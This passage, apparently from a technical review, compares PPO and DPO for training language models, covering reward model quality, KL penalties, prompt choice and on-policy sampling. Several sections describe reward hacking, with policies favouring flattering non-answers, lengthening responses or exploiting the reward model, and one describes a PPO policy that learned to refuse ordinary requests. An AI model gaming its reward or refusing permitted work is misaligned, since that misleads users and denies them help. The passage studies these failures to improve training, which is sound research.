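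This supports the explanation for Ivison and colleagues' success with a batch of 64, because a value model is most useful when batches are small. It also means that a PPO run with small batches and a badly trained value model lacks both main ways to control noise. For pass/fail rewards, a sensible starting point is a gradient batch large enough to contain several successes, a learning rate tuned for that size, and as few updates per rollout batch as the compute budget allows.

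## Choosing the reward model and the training prompts

Good PPO settings help the policy achieve a higher reward. Whether its responses also improve depends on the reward model and the training prompts.

### How reward errors enter PPO

PPO computes every token's advantage from the reward model's score, so an error in that score changes which responses become more likely. In standard DPO, which doesn't use a score, the closest equivalent to reward quality is the accuracy and coverage of the preference labels. Someone with a better reward model can swap it into PPO, but to improve DPO they would have to use it to relabel the existing pairs or to label new ones, as in iterative DPO.

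Suppose the three-response example from the first section has a fourth response, D, a long and flattering non-answer. The reference model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.19 and 0.01. Their true rewards are 1, 0, 2 and 0, but the reward model wrongly gives D a reward of 4. The table shows the policy that an ideal PPO run would reach.

| | Share of D | Average score from the faulty reward model | True average reward | True average reward with an accurate reward model |
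|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| β = 2 | 4% | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| β = 1 | 15% | 1.76 | 1.15 | 1.36 |
| β = 0.5 | 67% | 3.25 | 0.55 | 1.70 |

Lowering β to 1 improves the true reward despite the reward model's error. Lowering it to 0.5 nearly doubles the reward model's score again, but the policy becomes worse than the reference model. This is over-optimization, also called reward hacking. With an accurate reward model, the lowest β gives the best policy. A better reward model therefore improves the policy at a given β and also makes a lower β safe.

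### Ivison and colleagues' four reward models

Ivison and colleagues trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. For each size, they trained one model on UltraFeedback's 60,908 comparisons and another on a mixture of 259,851 comparisons from six datasets, including UltraFeedback.

They tested the reward models directly with RewardBench and best-of-16 sampling. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. In best-of-16 sampling, the reward model picks one of 16 responses from the SFT model, and that response is graded. They then used each reward model to train the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 policy with PPO on the UltraFeedback prompts.

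| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16, average | Best-of-16, GSM8K | PPO, GSM8K | PPO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 67.0 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 60.6 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

(The two averages cover different sets of benchmarks, so they aren't comparable with each other.)

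The 13B mixed model scored highest on RewardBench, by about 6 points, but produced the worst policy of the four. The 13B UltraFeedback model came last on both direct tests but produced the second-best policy, behind the 70B UltraFeedback model. The reward model that did best in best-of-16 sampling also produced the best PPO policy.

The math scores suggest that the reward model isn't the only limit on PPO's performance. The SFT model solved 46 percent of GSM8K problems. Using the 13B UltraFeedback reward model to choose among 16 attempts raised this by 14.5 points, but PPO with the same reward model raised it by only 7. With the 70B mixed reward model, choosing among 16 attempts added 21.5 points and PPO added 5.5. Both reward models could often pick out a correct solution, but PPO didn't train the policy to write one nearly as reliably on the first attempt.

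### How much of PPO's lead comes from the larger reward model

On UltraFeedback, DPO averaged 61.0. PPO led by 1.2 points with the 13B reward model and by 1.8 with the 70B one, so a third of the final gap came from using the larger reward model. Most of that 0.6-point gain came from GSM8K, where the score rose 5 points. GSM8K makes up half of one of the six categories, so its rise added about 0.4 points to the average.

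This estimate of a third is rough. Ivison and colleagues also lowered β from 0.05 to 0.0325 for the larger reward models, so the extra 0.6 points reflect both changes. If the 13B run's average was 61.7, as their appendix reports, the larger reward model accounted for 1.1 of the 1.8 points, or about three fifths. With Llama 3, replacing an 8B reward model with a 70B one increased PPO's lead over DPO from 0.8 to 1.7 points, so the larger model accounted for just over half of the final lead.

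Other studies also find that larger reward models help most with reasoning. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compared PPO with reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. The larger one gave better results in math, science questions and coding, but the smaller one did clearly better on AlignBench, a test of general assistance. The paper suggests this may be because larger reward models overfit noise in human preferences.

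*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia's report on a family of reasoning models, found more benefit from larger reward models. It compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, each used with the same 7-billion-parameter policy. With the largest reward model, the policy got its best score on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, and scored about 3 points higher on a math competition than with the smallest. Coding scores differed by less than 1 point.

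### Over-optimization and the KL penalty

Ivison and colleagues tried values of β between 0.01 and 0.05. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, the policy's average score fell sharply as β decreased. The 70B model worked with lower values, and its best score came at a lower β than the 13B model's. The four-response example shows the same pattern, which means that comparing two reward models at a single β can favor one of them.

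Unlike scores on the other benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest at the lowest β, where GSM8K scores had dropped. GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback data and also judges AlpacaEval, so a policy trained to maximize the reward model's score will tend to score well with GPT-4 too. The AlpacaEval win rate can therefore keep rising while the policy gets worse at other things.

Training for longer had a similar effect. When the group continued its best run for three passes over the prompts, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving, but IFEval scores peaked halfway through the first pass and GSM8K scores peaked at the end of it. Someone using only AlpacaEval 2 to decide when to stop would have trained at least three times as long as was best for math.

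Policies often raise their reward by writing longer responses. In the *Nemotron-Cascade* experiments, this happened with the 7B reward model, while response lengths stayed much more stable with the 72B model. Only the smaller reward models needed a KL penalty and normalized rewards to keep training stable.

Best-of-N sampling can miss these problems because it stays close to the original model. By the formula in the second section, best-of-16 has a KL of only about 1.8 from that model. PPO can move much further and reach responses that the reward model misjudges. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives an example with a 1-billion-parameter policy. Three types of reward model performed about equally well in best-of-N sampling, but with two of them, the policy soon got worse during PPO, as measured by a larger, separate reward model used as a proxy for human judgment.

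### Whether better benchmark scores produce better policies

Ivison and colleagues tested only four reward models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested many more on a harder benchmark. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. The researchers then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model. The SFT model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and its DPO version averaged 60.3.

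| Reward model's starting point and data | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, DPO's preference data | 6 | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3, DPO's data and Skywork data | 3 | 64.8–68.7 | 51.7–53.8 | 59.8–60.4 |
| Tülu 3, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, either or both datasets | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
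| Tülu 3, reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The benchmark did identify very bad reward models. Among the rest, those built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 responses, but they gave the worst results in PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the policy and the model the reward model was built on. Lowering β to 0.0325 didn't remove the problem.

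The choice of reward model can change whether DPO or PPO appears better. With the highest-scoring reward model in the table, PPO reached 54.5 and trailed DPO by 5.8 points. With a reward model that scored 17 points lower on the benchmark, PPO reached 60.7, slightly ahead of DPO. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a good reward model's recipe to one's own SFT model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

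Later studies also found that a reward model's benchmark accuracy poorly predicted how much the policy improved. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using a simpler relative of PPO that has no value model. The correlation between ranking accuracy and policy improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

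This is partly because ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally. In the four-response example, only 2 percent of random pairs from the reference model contain D, so the mistake that ruins the policy would barely lower accuracy on such pairs. Some other mistakes do little harm. If a reward model ranks two bad responses in the wrong order but scores both below the policy's current average, training will usually make both less likely.

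Shang and colleagues also prove that some reward model errors can help. When a mediocre response is much more common than the best one, an accurate reward pulls the policy toward the mediocre response first, and the policy can stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score lets the policy move straight to the best one. The proof covers a simplified policy and a single prompt, but an adjusted accuracy measure based on this reasoning usually predicted real training results better than standard accuracy.

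Reward models that explain their verdicts have a similar problem. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than 1 point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising. RRM-32B had more often picked the right response for a bad reason, such as the response's formatting. On one benchmark, this happened in 59 percent of its correct verdicts, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B.

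A benchmark closer to the intended use may work better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with PPO and best-of-N results than those of other benchmarks. Still, the safest way to choose between a few plausible reward models is to run PPO briefly with each and evaluate the resulting policies on the actual tasks.

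### Choosing the prompts

Unlike standard DPO, PPO can use prompts without labelled responses, so developers can add prompts from a domain they care about without paying for labels.

Ivison and colleagues tested this on math by training on prompts from the GSM8K training set. With a 70B UltraFeedback reward model, accuracy rose from the SFT model's 46 percent to 62 percent. Training with the same reward model on UltraFeedback prompts reached 58 percent, so matching the prompts to the test added only about 4 of the 16 points. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, math prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback prompts, possibly because the reward model was less accurate on unfamiliar prompts.

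For a general assistant, the group mixed math and coding prompts with UltraFeedback prompts, keeping the total at 60,908. The average score fell by between 0.3 and 0.7 points with all four reward models. With the 13B mixed reward model, it fell to 60.9, just below DPO's 61.0. Changing the reward model and the prompt set was therefore enough to erase PPO's lead on UltraFeedback.

The Llama 3 run with mixed prompts did much worse. Its average fell from 65.8 to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3, and its reasoning score dropped by 20 points. This is a single run, and the drop has no clear explanation, but it shows that adding unlabelled prompts doesn't always improve results.

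More prompts don't necessarily help either. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a PPO run with 5 million new prompts that brought no improvement. The researchers read the highest-reward responses and found that many exploited the reward model and were worse than the reference answers. They then selected prompts on which the model's responses scored low, because these left more to learn and were less prone to reward hacking.

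### Test results as the reward

Programming tests avoid most of these problems, and Xu and colleagues used them to reward PPO in their code experiments. But access to the tests doesn't by itself explain PPO's large lead on code, because iterative DPO used the same tests to label its pairs and solved only 3.2 percent of CodeContest problems, far fewer than the SFT model. Standard DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, solved none. The original sentiment experiment showed that a perfect reward doesn't guarantee success for PPO either.

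A program that passes most of its tests can receive either partial credit or no reward. Shang and colleagues compared these two approaches on prompts with two requirements. When one requirement was much easier, giving half the reward for meeting it could lead the model to learn only that one, while rewarding only complete success let it learn both. Partial credit is still useful in some cases, particularly when the model almost never succeeds completely.

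### What an equal-information comparison would hold fixed

A 70B reward model, extra prompts and test results all give PPO information that standard DPO doesn't have. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, discuss this problem for their own method, which also uses a reward model. They argue that a fair comparison with PPO needs the same reward model, the same prompts and a matched generation budget, and that DPO isn't a "same-information" baseline. (Their own small experiment compares the method only with DPO, which they acknowledge.)

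For DPO and PPO, this suggests two kinds of comparison, one with equal labels and one with an equal scorer.

| | Equal labels: standard DPO and PPO | Equal scorer: iterative DPO and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | The same pairs train DPO and PPO's reward model | The same pairs train the shared reward model |
| Reward model | Same starting model as the policy | The same model or tests judge both methods' responses |
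| Prompts | Only those in the labelled pairs | The same pool, including any unlabelled prompts |
| Generated responses | PPO only | The same number for both methods |

The argument for giving DPO and PPO equal information is that otherwise nobody can tell whether the algorithm or the extra information caused the result. A 70B reward model has learned things in pre-training that a 13B policy hasn't, and PPO transfers some of that knowledge to the policy. A DPO user could get some of the same benefit by having the 70B model label new pairs, so crediting the whole gain to PPO would overstate what the algorithm contributes.

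The case against withholding a separate reward model and unlabelled prompts from PPO is that being able to use them is much of the reason to run it. Ivison and colleagues describe the use of unlabelled prompts as one of PPO's strengths. A larger reward model also adds no compute when running the finished policy. Someone choosing a training method wants the best model their resources can produce, and a comparison that withholds those resources from PPO could lead them to the wrong choice.

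Each argument is right, but for a different question. A comparison meant to show that one algorithm is better must at least give both equal labels. If the goal is to decide which method to use, each should get everything available, so the comparison with PPO should include iterative DPO as well as standard DPO.

A reward model can still help when it is trained on the same preference labels as DPO. Swamy and colleagues trained one on DPO's summarization pairs, starting from the same SFT model, and used it to label new responses. Further DPO training on those responses improved even a model already trained with DPO, without any new human judgments.

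The main comparison by Ivison and colleagues meets the equal-labels standard, with PPO ahead by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback and 0.7 on average. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues found that PPO averaged 60.1 with the six reward models trained only on DPO's preference data, against 60.3 for DPO. They reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which should have favored PPO. However, the preference data included responses from the SFT model, which may have made DPO unusually strong. With equal labels, PPO's average advantage on these general benchmarks ranges from nothing to about 1 point.

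There is less evidence from comparisons in which both methods have an equal scorer. On the HH dialogue data, Xu and colleagues used a learned reward model for both iterative DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 36 times and iterative DPO's 28 times, with 36 ties. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur almost four times in ten. On SafeRLHF, giving DPO a reward model closed the safety gap, and both Llama 2 models were safe more than 99 percent of the time. PPO was still much more helpful, with a score of 1.69 against −2.96 for iterative DPO.

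## Separating the algorithm from the source of its training samples

PPO trains on responses that the policy has just written, while standard DPO trains on a fixed dataset. Fresh samples could explain some of PPO's lead in 2024, but settings also matter, because PPO with poor settings has lost to DPO. In the APPS experiments by Xu and colleagues, PPO without advantage normalization did far worse than iterative DPO. In the original sentiment experiment, DPO beat PPO even though PPO had fresh samples and the true reward.

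Even when PPO is well tuned, fresh samples may account for much of the gap between PPO and DPO. Xu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for this, and other groups have tested it by changing the samples while keeping the loss the same.

### What Theorem 4.1 proves

Theorem 4.1 in Xu and colleagues' paper compares two sets of policies. Π_PPO contains every policy that can result from fitting a reward model perfectly to a preference dataset and then optimizing perfectly against it. Π_DPO contains every policy that minimizes the DPO loss on the same dataset. The theorem states that Π_PPO is a proper subset of Π_DPO, so DPO can produce every policy that PPO can, plus some that PPO can't.

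Every PPO solution is also a DPO solution, which follows from the algebra in the first section. If a policy is optimal for some reward model, its implicit reward differs from that model's reward only by a constant for each prompt. Its DPO loss therefore equals the reward model's loss, which is already as low as possible. This means DPO isn't protected from reward hacking, because any policy that PPO reaches by exploiting a faulty reward model also minimizes the DPO loss.

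To show that DPO has additional solutions, Xu and colleagues use the three-response example from the third section, in which the third response has a reference probability of zero. If the trained policy gives the preferred first response and the rejected second one probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

log(1 + (b/a)^β).

This is zero for a policy of (0.1, 0, 0.9), which PPO can't reach because the third response keeps its probability of zero.

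The example depends on the third response having a reference probability of exactly zero. Rafailov and colleagues' theorem requires the reference model to give every response a probability above zero, as real language models do. Suppose the third response has a reference probability of one in a million and β is 0.1. If the reward model wrongly scores it 1.53 higher than the first response, PPO will prefer it nine to one as well. No comparison involves the third response, so the reward model's loss does not rule out this mistake.

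The same argument works in general. If every response has a positive probability under both the reference model and a DPO solution, then β log(π/π_ref) is a valid reward function that minimizes the reward loss, and PPO's optimum for that reward is the same DPO solution. The sets of PPO and DPO solutions are then equal, so the theorem no longer shows a difference between the methods.

With only a single comparison, the reward model's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so no finite rewards minimize it and Π_PPO, taken literally, is empty. Adding noise to the labels easily fixes this, but not the zero. If annotators preferred the first response 80 percent of the time, the loss would have a minimum at a reward gap of 1.39, and DPO could still put any share of the probability on the third response.

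The theorem also doesn't predict which solution DPO training will find. Suppose the model has a separate adjustable score for each response, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. DPO's gradient then raises the first response's score, lowers the second's by the same amount and leaves the third's unchanged, which in this example makes the third response less likely. For an unseen response to become more likely, training on one pair has to change the scores of other responses too, which happens in a neural network because the scores depend on shared parameters.

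Xu and colleagues tested this with small neural networks on a task with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though no comparison covered it. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept the policy from moving toward them. The experiment is better evidence than the theorem because the reference model gave a positive probability to the response that DPO made more likely, but the task is tiny.

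### Changing DPO's starting point and data

Xu and colleagues then tested whether DPO performs worse when its training data differs from the model's own outputs, a mismatch they call distribution shift. On SafeRLHF, they started with a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and reduced the mismatch by fine-tuning the model further on SafeRLHF's safe responses. For iterative DPO, they also generated new responses with the resulting model and labelled them with a reward model.

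| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after SFT on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The additional fine-tuning raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points, but some of this gain probably came from a better starting model. The main results list an SFT model that is safe 52.1 percent of the time. If this is the model fine-tuned on safe responses, the fine-tuning added 10.5 points before DPO began. The fine-tuning also raised helpfulness by 2.78 for PPO and 2.57 for DPO, while PPO's safety rate had almost no room to improve. The results therefore don't show that a mismatch hurts only DPO.

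In the first round of iteration, safety rose by another 15 points while helpfulness fell by 1.6. So fresh samples and a reward model can explain the safety gap, but PPO's lead in helpfulness must have another cause. One possible cause is that PPO generated new samples for every batch, while iterative DPO did so only four times.

Xu and colleagues also removed some of the preference pairs and trained both methods on what remained.

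| Pairs used | DPO, safe | DPO, helpfulness | PPO, safe | PPO, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 | 92.6% | 5.88 |
| Only pairs of one safe and one unsafe response | 95.8% | −2.86 | 94.9% | −8.04 |

In the last row, DPO was slightly safer than PPO and far more helpful. Xu and colleagues explain that the reward model learned only about safety from these pairs, so PPO's policy often refused to answer at all. Training on its own samples didn't protect PPO, because the reward model approved of the refusals. This matters for their headline comparison on Llama 2, which sets the DPO model from the last row against the PPO model from the first. (DPO had an advantage here too, since its runs started from the model fine-tuned on safe responses and PPO's apparently didn't.)

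On APPS, DPO's performance seems to depend heavily on the reference model. With the pre-trained 13-billion-parameter Code Llama as the reference, DPO solved 0.24 percent of problems and PPO solved 13.8 percent. With the SFT model as the reference, DPO solved 12.8 percent and PPO 15.1 percent. Xu and colleagues conclude that distribution shift affects DPO more than PPO.

These scores are averages over three difficulty levels. Weighting the published results by the number of problems at each level gives 12.7 percent for the SFT model, so DPO's 12.8 percent was no improvement on the model it started from. The pre-trained model solved about 8.5 percent with a few examples in its prompt, so 0.24 percent is a collapse. PPO improved on both starting models. A better-matched reference model prevented the collapse, but DPO still learned nothing measurable. That reference model was also better at programming,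 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch.

Narrower data can also hurt PPO, because its reward model is trained on the same pairs. When Xu and colleagues used only one subset of the HH data, PPO's reward fell from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's from 0.615 to 0.544. The SFT model scored 0.532. PPO lost more in absolute terms but kept 38 percent of its improvement over the SFT model, compared with 14 percent for DPO.

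### How much the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) explain more carefully in *The Importance of Online Data* why narrow data could hurt DPO more. They object that the three-response example assumes arbitrarily large reward errors and noiseless labels, which would require infinite rewards. In their own example, DPO's implicit rewards are nearly correct for the two responses that the reference model can produce.

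Suppose both implicit rewards are too low by 0.1. The policy then gives these two responses a total probability of e^(−0.1/β), and the rest goes to the third. With β = 0.1, the third response gets 63 percent. A small error can therefore move a lot of probability to the third response when β is small. But the third response has a reference probability of exactly zero, so this example also violates the condition in Rafailov and colleagues' theorem.

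Song and colleagues measure coverage with the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), which shows how much more often a policy produces a response than the reference model does. They prove that if DPO's implicit reward has an average squared error of ε on responses from the reference model, DPO falls short of the optimum by at most order C√ε, where C is the largest ratio that any policy could have for any response. The bound for RLHF has the same form, but C only needs to cover policies whose KL from the reference model is at most 2R/β, where R is the largest score the reward model can give. RLHF's constant is therefore never larger than DPO's and can be much smaller.

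The difference arises because only RLHF computes its KL penalty on the policy's own samples. RLHF's guarantee also requires a limit on the reward, which Song and colleagues justify by noting that implementations commonly clip or normalize rewards. They acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same example without that limit.

For real language models, these bounds are too loose to predict the size of the gap. Every response has a positive reference probability, so C is always finite, but it can be enormous. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so DPO's constant is at least 10³⁰. RLHF's limit is also loose, since the allowed KL is 200 if scores range from −5 to 5 and β is 0.05.

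Song and colleagues also tested the idea with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). HyPO trains on the same fixed pairs as DPO, but it also samples new responses from the policy to compute a KL penalty. It uses no labels for these responses and no reward model. The table shows results for Reddit summaries, averaged over three random seeds, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Pythia model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO's KL | HyPO's KL |
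|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

Fresh samples raised the win rate by 4 to 6 points even without new labels, so some of PPO's advantage may come from applying the KL penalty to the policy's own samples. HyPO still had a lower win rate than published PPO results in a similar setup. A larger β would probably have reduced DPO's drift too, and comparing HyPO with DPO at equal KL would show whether the fresh samples helped beyond reducing drift.

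### The same loss with different samples

The cleanest test of fresh samples comes from Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They compared online and offline versions of the same loss, IPO, and did not run PPO. IPO is a close relative of DPO that moves the difference between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target.

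An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges, first to relabel four preference datasets and later to evaluate the trained policies. The offline version trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online version, the policy generated two responses to each prompt. A smaller preference model, trained on the same relabelled pairs, picked the preferred one, so both versions relied on the larger model's labels.

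Tang and colleagues tried three learning rates, three regularization strengths and two training lengths for the offline version, but only one setting for the online version, which earlier work had tuned on the summarization task. Online training still reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at equal KL. Its lead was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two datasets.

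They then investigated what made the fresh samples better. They saved all the pairs from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Shuffling them keeps the same prompts, responses and labels, but the policy no longer trains on responses when it would have generated them itself. On three of the four datasets, training on the shuffled pairs was hardly better than ordinary offline training. On the fourth, a set of chatbot comparisons, it did nearly as well as online training.

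This shows that the main cause on those three datasets was training the policy on responses it was currently likely to write, not a wider variety of responses or better labels. The responses didn't have to match the current policy perfectly, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

Training on better responses didn't help either. When Tang and colleagues built an offline dataset from the responses of a fully trained online policy, a new policy trained on it barely improved on the SFT model. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the SFT model, where training started. With a fixed dataset, pairs from one's own SFT model are therefore a better choice than pairs from a stronger model.

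Two further results limit how far these findings apply. When the group replaced IPO with a loss that imitates the better of two responses, training on the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. With larger policies of up to 11 billion parameters, training on the shuffled pairs also came closer to matching online training on two of the three tasks. The timing of the samples may therefore matter less for the 7- to 34-billion-parameter models in the PPO comparisons than for a 770-million-parameter one.

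Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, varied the samples for PPO as well. On artificial tasks where the true reward depended only on response length, they kept PPO's gradient batch at 64 but raised the rollout batch from 64 to as many as 256, so that later updates used older samples. Several of these researchers, including Rafailov, also co-wrote the original DPO paper.

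Older samples slowed PPO down when the reward favored very short responses, which the reference model rarely wrote, but made almost no difference when the reward favored a typical length of 203. Fresh samples therefore matter most when good responses are rare under the reference model. This would fit the large gap between PPO and DPO on CodeContest, where the SFT model seldom wrote a correct program, and the small gap for general assistants.

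Tajwar and colleagues also tried DPO with on-policy data. The policy generated several responses to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. On the tasks that favored short responses, on-policy DPO beat both offline DPO and PPO. On the task that favored a typical length, all the methods performed about equally well. The result shows that PPO's objective isn't necessary to benefit from fresh samples. However, length is an unusually simple reward, and Tajwar and colleagues caution that on-policy DPO won't always beat PPO.

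This fits the math results in the first section, where Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO did about as well as GRPO. Semi-online DPO, which refreshes the model that writes the responses only every few updates, did about as well as fully online DPO, consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that slightly stale samples do no harm.

| | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
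| Tang and colleagues | Order of the pairs | Loss, responses and labels | Shuffling removed most of the benefit on three of four datasets |
| Song and colleagues | KL penalty on fresh samples | DPO loss and labelled pairs | 4 to 6 points more on summarization |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Offline or online sampling | DPO loss | About 5 points more on math |
| Tajwar and colleagues | PPO or DPO loss | On-policy samples | DPO ahead on two of three length tasks |

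These experiments suggest that fresh samples matter more than the choice between PPO's loss and DPO's. This is still uncertain for difficult code, where iterative DPO did badly but renewed its samples only in rounds. A fairer comparison would sample almost continuously for DPO and label those samples with the same tests used for PPO.

### Misleading signs during DPO training

DPO's accuracy on preference pairs poorly predicts the quality of its responses. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, offline policies ranked 60 to 70 percent of the original pairs correctly and online policies did no better than chance, yet the online policies produced better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy and win rate had almost no correlation.

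The probability of the preferred responses can also fall during successful training. It fell in all of Tang and colleagues' runs, most sharply in the offline ones. Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO made both responses in a pair less likely when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, the preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. They suggest that this is because UltraFeedback often pairs responses from models of very different ability, and such responses are easier to tell apart.

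The responses that gain probability instead can be better or worse than those in the data. On CodeContest they were evidently worse, since Xu and colleagues report that the DPO model wrote many meaningless code snippets.

### When the policy can't represent the optimum

Better coverage doesn't solve every problem with DPO. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can make a policy worse even with unlimited data and a reference model that gives every response the same probability. The cause is misspecification, meaning the policy can't represent the solution it is supposed to learn.

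In their example, three responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has only one adjustable parameter, θ, and gives the best, middle and worst responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. Raising θ makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, DPO correctly learns to favor the middle one, but it can do this only by raising θ. The table shows the example worked out for β = 1.

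| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs middle against worst | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward model | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.42 |
| Optimum without the restriction on the policy | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2.58 |

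Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO chooses the policy whose implicit rewards best predict the comparisons, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the policy can represent the true reward, these weights don't affect the result. If it can't, DPO gives up accuracy on rare pairs to do better on common ones. RLHF also makes a tradeoff in that case, but it does so by maximizing average reward minus the KL penalty, which is the actual goal.

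Pairs sampled from the reference model would make all three comparisons equally common, as in the third row. This improves DPO considerably but still leaves it short of RLHF. Fresh samples don't always close this gap, and Shi and colleagues' proof of this covers even a sampling method designed to bring the two objectives together. (With finite data, a reward model would also be unreliable if it saw very few comparisons that involved the best response.)

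Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO when the policy and the reward model are equally expressive but both too limited. The reward model learns from a fixed set of responses, while online DPO can concentrate on those the policy currently produces. In this analysis, online DPO gets labels that follow the true preferences. In practice, the labels usually come from a reward model, which reintroduces its errors.

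Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on a safety task with GPT-2-large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layer block and output head.

| Policy | Reward used by RLHF | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the layers frozen | True reward | RLHF |
| All layers trained | Limited reward model | Online DPO |
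| Half of the layers frozen | Limited reward model | Online DPO |

The results matched the theory across three random seeds. RLHF and online DPO should have the same optimum with a fully trained policy and the true reward, but RLHF did better when the rewards were made larger. The theory also predicts this, because online DPO's objective approximates RLHF's less accurately when the rewards are large.

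These restrictions are artificial, but Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder task in ordinary language models too. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while DPO's policy has to assign every token a probability that depends on how good the possible continuations are and how likely the reference model is to write them. This may help explain why Swamy and colleagues could improve a DPO model using a reward model trained on the same pairs, as the previous section described. Shi and colleagues also cite other runs in that study, in which online DPO improved little on DPO with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, as evidence that the policy was too limited for fresh samples to help.

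Shi and colleagues also use their theory to explain published comparisons between DPO and PPO. They attribute PPO's success in Xu and colleagues' experiments to a perfect reward signal. This explanation is reasonable for the code experiments but not for SafeRLHF, where PPO used a learned reward model. They attribute DPO's win in the original sentiment experiment to PPO's weak reward model, but that can't explain why DPO also beat the PPO runs that used the true reward.

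## Matching the tuning effort and measuring the difference

Any explanation of PPO's lead in 2024 assumes that researchers tuned both methods about equally well and that the lead is larger than the measurement error. Neither assumption is certain. Researchers may have tuned PPO too little in the 2023 comparison and DPO too little in the 2024 comparisons.

### What each study searched

| | 2023 sentiment experiment | Xu and colleagues | Ivison and colleagues |
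|---|---|---|---|
| DPO: β | 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 |
| DPO: learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00000005, 0.0000005, 0.000005 |
| DPO: other settings | None reported | Batch size | None reported |
| DPO: passes over the data | Until convergence | 2 on dialogue, 1 on code | 3 |
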